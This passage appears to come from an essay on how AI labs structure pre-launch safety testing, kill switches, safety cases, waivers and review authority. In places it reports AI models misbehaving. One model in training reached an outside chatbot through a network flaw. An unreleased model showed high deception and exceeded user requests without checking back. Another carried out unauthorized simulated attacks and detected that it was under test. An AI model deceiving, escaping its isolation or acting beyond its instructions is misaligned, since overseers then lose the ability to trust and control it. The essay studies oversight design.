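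Splitting the process into stages makes less depend on the last week before launch. By then, the lab should already have test results and monitoring records from internal use. The reviews can't prevent every problem, however. The breach of Hugging Face happened during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, before any release review would have taken place.

For the research stage, OpenAI therefore relies mostly on isolating models and being able to stop them quickly. On September 20, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a flaw in its network settings. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. If the alert was serious enough to fall under the 30-minute rule OpenAI introduced in August, staff missed the deadline by a wide margin.

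OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if the researcher forgot to write a way to stop the output into the program, and output also stops if the central system fails. This redesign is stronger than a reminder because a hurried researcher has no step to skip. But a person may still have to decide to give the order, and on September 20 people took far longer than the software did.

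### Arguments instead of lists

OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, which other safety-critical industries already use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organized argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

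In a safety case, each claim depends on others. For example, the claim that a model can't break into a well-defended network might depend on the claim that testers tried hard enough, which depends on their having made 500 attempts with good tools. If the team makes only 20 attempts, it has to explain why the conclusion still holds, whereas with a checklist it could tick "cyber evaluation complete" without explaining the shortfall.

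A good writer can cover a gap in a safety case with a plausible paragraph. Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research was at least structured, but METR found it inadequate. A safety case needs a critical reader with enough time to find the gaps, and launch pressure is likely to shorten that time.

### The model that did not launch

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back.

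OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is a clear public case of evaluation results stopping a launch that had a planned date. The decision was also expensive, because it came just before DevDay, OpenAI's developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Jackson also notes that investors had been reacting badly to safety concerns, which makes it less likely that the announcement was a publicity stunt.

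Some circumstances made the decision to shelve the model easier than it might be next time. OpenAI had spent the summer explaining its agents' misbehaviour, so a release that went wrong would have been unusually damaging. It had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models eight days earlier. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, so it did not lose all the work. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, perhaps a month after the shelved model would have come out.

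It isn't clear from Jain's explanation whether OpenAI had set a numerical limit before it saw the results. This matters less here than usual, because a company that adjusts its standard under launch pressure would normally do so to let the model pass.

A rule that blocks a release after a bad result only helps if the tests can produce such a result, and the case is weaker evidence of whether the tests are good enough. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month after its own evaluations found the model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. On the day OpenAI confirmed that it was shelving 6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models, according to Jackson. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so the result may not predict its behaviour elsewhere.

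Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it, because a private company has strong financial reasons to release its best model and rivals may be less careful. The Boeing case supports part of this argument, since the aviation regulator could keep its limit in place for as long as it wanted, while OpenAI could reverse its decision at any time.

### A report with its own calendar

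Anthropic has separated part of its safety work from its launches. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, whether or not it has a model to release. If a model is late, staff don't necessarily lose time for writing a report, and they can describe a serious risk in it without being the people who held up a launch that week.

The separation is incomplete because Anthropic must still publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, and that analysis comes under the same pressure as any other launch document. The report's due date can also make people rush, as the company's old rule requiring evaluations every three months did. A range of three to six months should help, provided staff don't start late because they treat six months as the target.

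The report may also end up only describing decisions already made. If Anthropic launches a model in March and doesn't fully analyse it until June, the analysis can change later decisions but not the launch. A reporting calendar therefore works best alongside a short set of tests that the lab must run before every release.

### Putting the parts into an evaluation

The table applies six features of these redesigns to an evaluation. "Proposed" means that no large lab appears to have publicly described doing it.

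| Feature | What it would mean for an evaluation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, clearer steps | Reduce the final-week protocol to the tests that need the final model, and state how many runs each one requires | Proposed |
| Rules revised with their users | The people who run the tests rehearse them on an older model and help rewrite the steps that don't work | Partly adopted: OpenAI builds new tests from failures in internal use |
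| A protected minimum | Give the final tests a fixed number of days, counted from when the model is ready | Partly adopted: OpenAI's alignment evaluation must come before internal use |
| Recorded, expiring waivers | Let each waiver cover one test on one release | Proposed |
| Authority to stop outside the launch team | Let a reviewer with no responsibility for the launch refuse to approve results from a shortened test | Partly adopted: labs have internal reviewers, but executives can overrule them |
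| Control of tempo | Don't schedule the next launch until staff have dealt with the deviations from the last one | Partly adopted: OpenAI has paused training, and Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a separate schedule |

Having fewer steps helps only if they are well chosen. A lab can do work such as building test tasks, recruiting experts and checking the grading software in the months before the final model exists. It might then only need to compare the tested and released weights, run the automated tests, make a set number of attempts at the most dangerous tasks, and review some transcripts.

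The people who run the tests should help choose which steps to rehearse, because they know which ones usually fail. Hale and Borys similarly try to combine fixed rules with workers' knowledge. A rehearsal is also an easy way to find out that a test described as taking two days takes four.

The protected minimum changes how the lab sets its launch date. Suppose the final tests take five days. If the lab announces a launch on the 20th and the final model arrives on the 18th, only two days remain for testing. If it instead promises a launch no earlier than five days after the final model is ready, a delay in training also delays the launch. The Navy's ships in Japan had no protected time for crew training, so missions could take up all the available time. Teams may start to treat the minimum as all the testing they need to do, so a lab should still plan for more than five days.

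The Navy's experience also suggests that an expiry date on a waiver matters only if something stops when it passes. Ships kept sailing after their certifications expired, and more than two-thirds of the expired certifications had been out of date for at least five months. In a lab, the software that publishes a model could block the release if a required test is missing and no current waiver covers it. Staff would record in each waiver the missing test, the reason, the person who approved it and what the lab can no longer rule out. They would need approval from someone more senior to use the same waiver on the next release.

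OpenAI already publishes a dated change log for Astra's system card, and an entry from September 9 clarifies which alignment tests staff had built after training the model. A log of waivers could use the same format, though a lab might have to keep some details private.

The authority to stop a launch is the hardest part of a procedure to reassign. At OpenAI, company leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under SUBSAFE the manager responsible for delivering a submarine can't certify it alone. A lab that wasn't ready to go as far as SUBSAFE could require executives who overrule a reviewer to do so in writing and send the board a copy before the launch. Executives would still make the final decision, but it would be more awkward for them to ignore a warning.

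Jackson wants governments to hold the authority instead, but this is only a proposal. The UK's AI Security Institute says that risk-management practices have fallen behind AI capabilities, but in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it also says that it does not seek to mandate requirements. It hopes to develop best practice with the companies.

The closest parallel to Boeing's cap as a limit on pace came in August, when OpenAI slowed work on Astra and told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. Unlike Boeing, OpenAI itself set the conditions for resuming its largest training run and judged whether it had met them.

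A lab that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for labs to coordinate their pace and for governments to change the labs' incentives and help with monitoring. At the time, OpenAI had not yet published specific proposals for this.

### What the protections cost

The most obvious drawback of protecting tests is delay. Suppose a lab's protected tests take ten days, and in three launches out of ten they find a problem that takes another ten days to fix and retest. The average launch is then three days later than if the lab had ignored the problems. But seven of the ten launches aren't delayed at all, while the other three are each delayed by ten days, perhaps after the company has already booked a venue. Managers will remember those three, which are also the launches where the tests were most useful.

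Some delays will be unnecessary because tests can raise false alarms. If one of the three problems turns out to be a broken grader, the lab has lost ten days for nothing. It can reduce the time lost by rehearsing the tests and keeping an earlier, fully tested version of the model ready to launch instead.

Bureaucracy is a drawback that takes longer to appear. Every approval takes time, and a reviewer who has to sign 40 forms for a minor update will soon sign them without reading. After an accident, organizations tend to add requirements and seldom remove any. If they don't also add people or time, staff have less time for each requirement, which is how shortcuts begin. OpenAI tries to limit the burden by matching requirements to the danger. In eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, research executive Amelia Glaese says that requirements "vary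 with the level of risk that we see". This is sensible, though it gives a hurried team a reason to argue that its model is low-risk.

For AI, the most serious drawback of rigid rules may be that they block better tests. Surgeons can use much the same checklist for years because patients don't change much, but a test of an AI model can become useless within months. OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. If Anthropic had barred any change to its placeholder autonomy tasks, its staff could not have replaced them with ones that were probably better.

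A lab could protect the time and purpose of a test while letting staff revise the test itself. For example, the protocol might reserve two days for measuring whether a model can work autonomously and name the current tasks, which staff could replace until they had seen the new model's scores. After that, they could still add a better test, but they would have to report the old one's results too.
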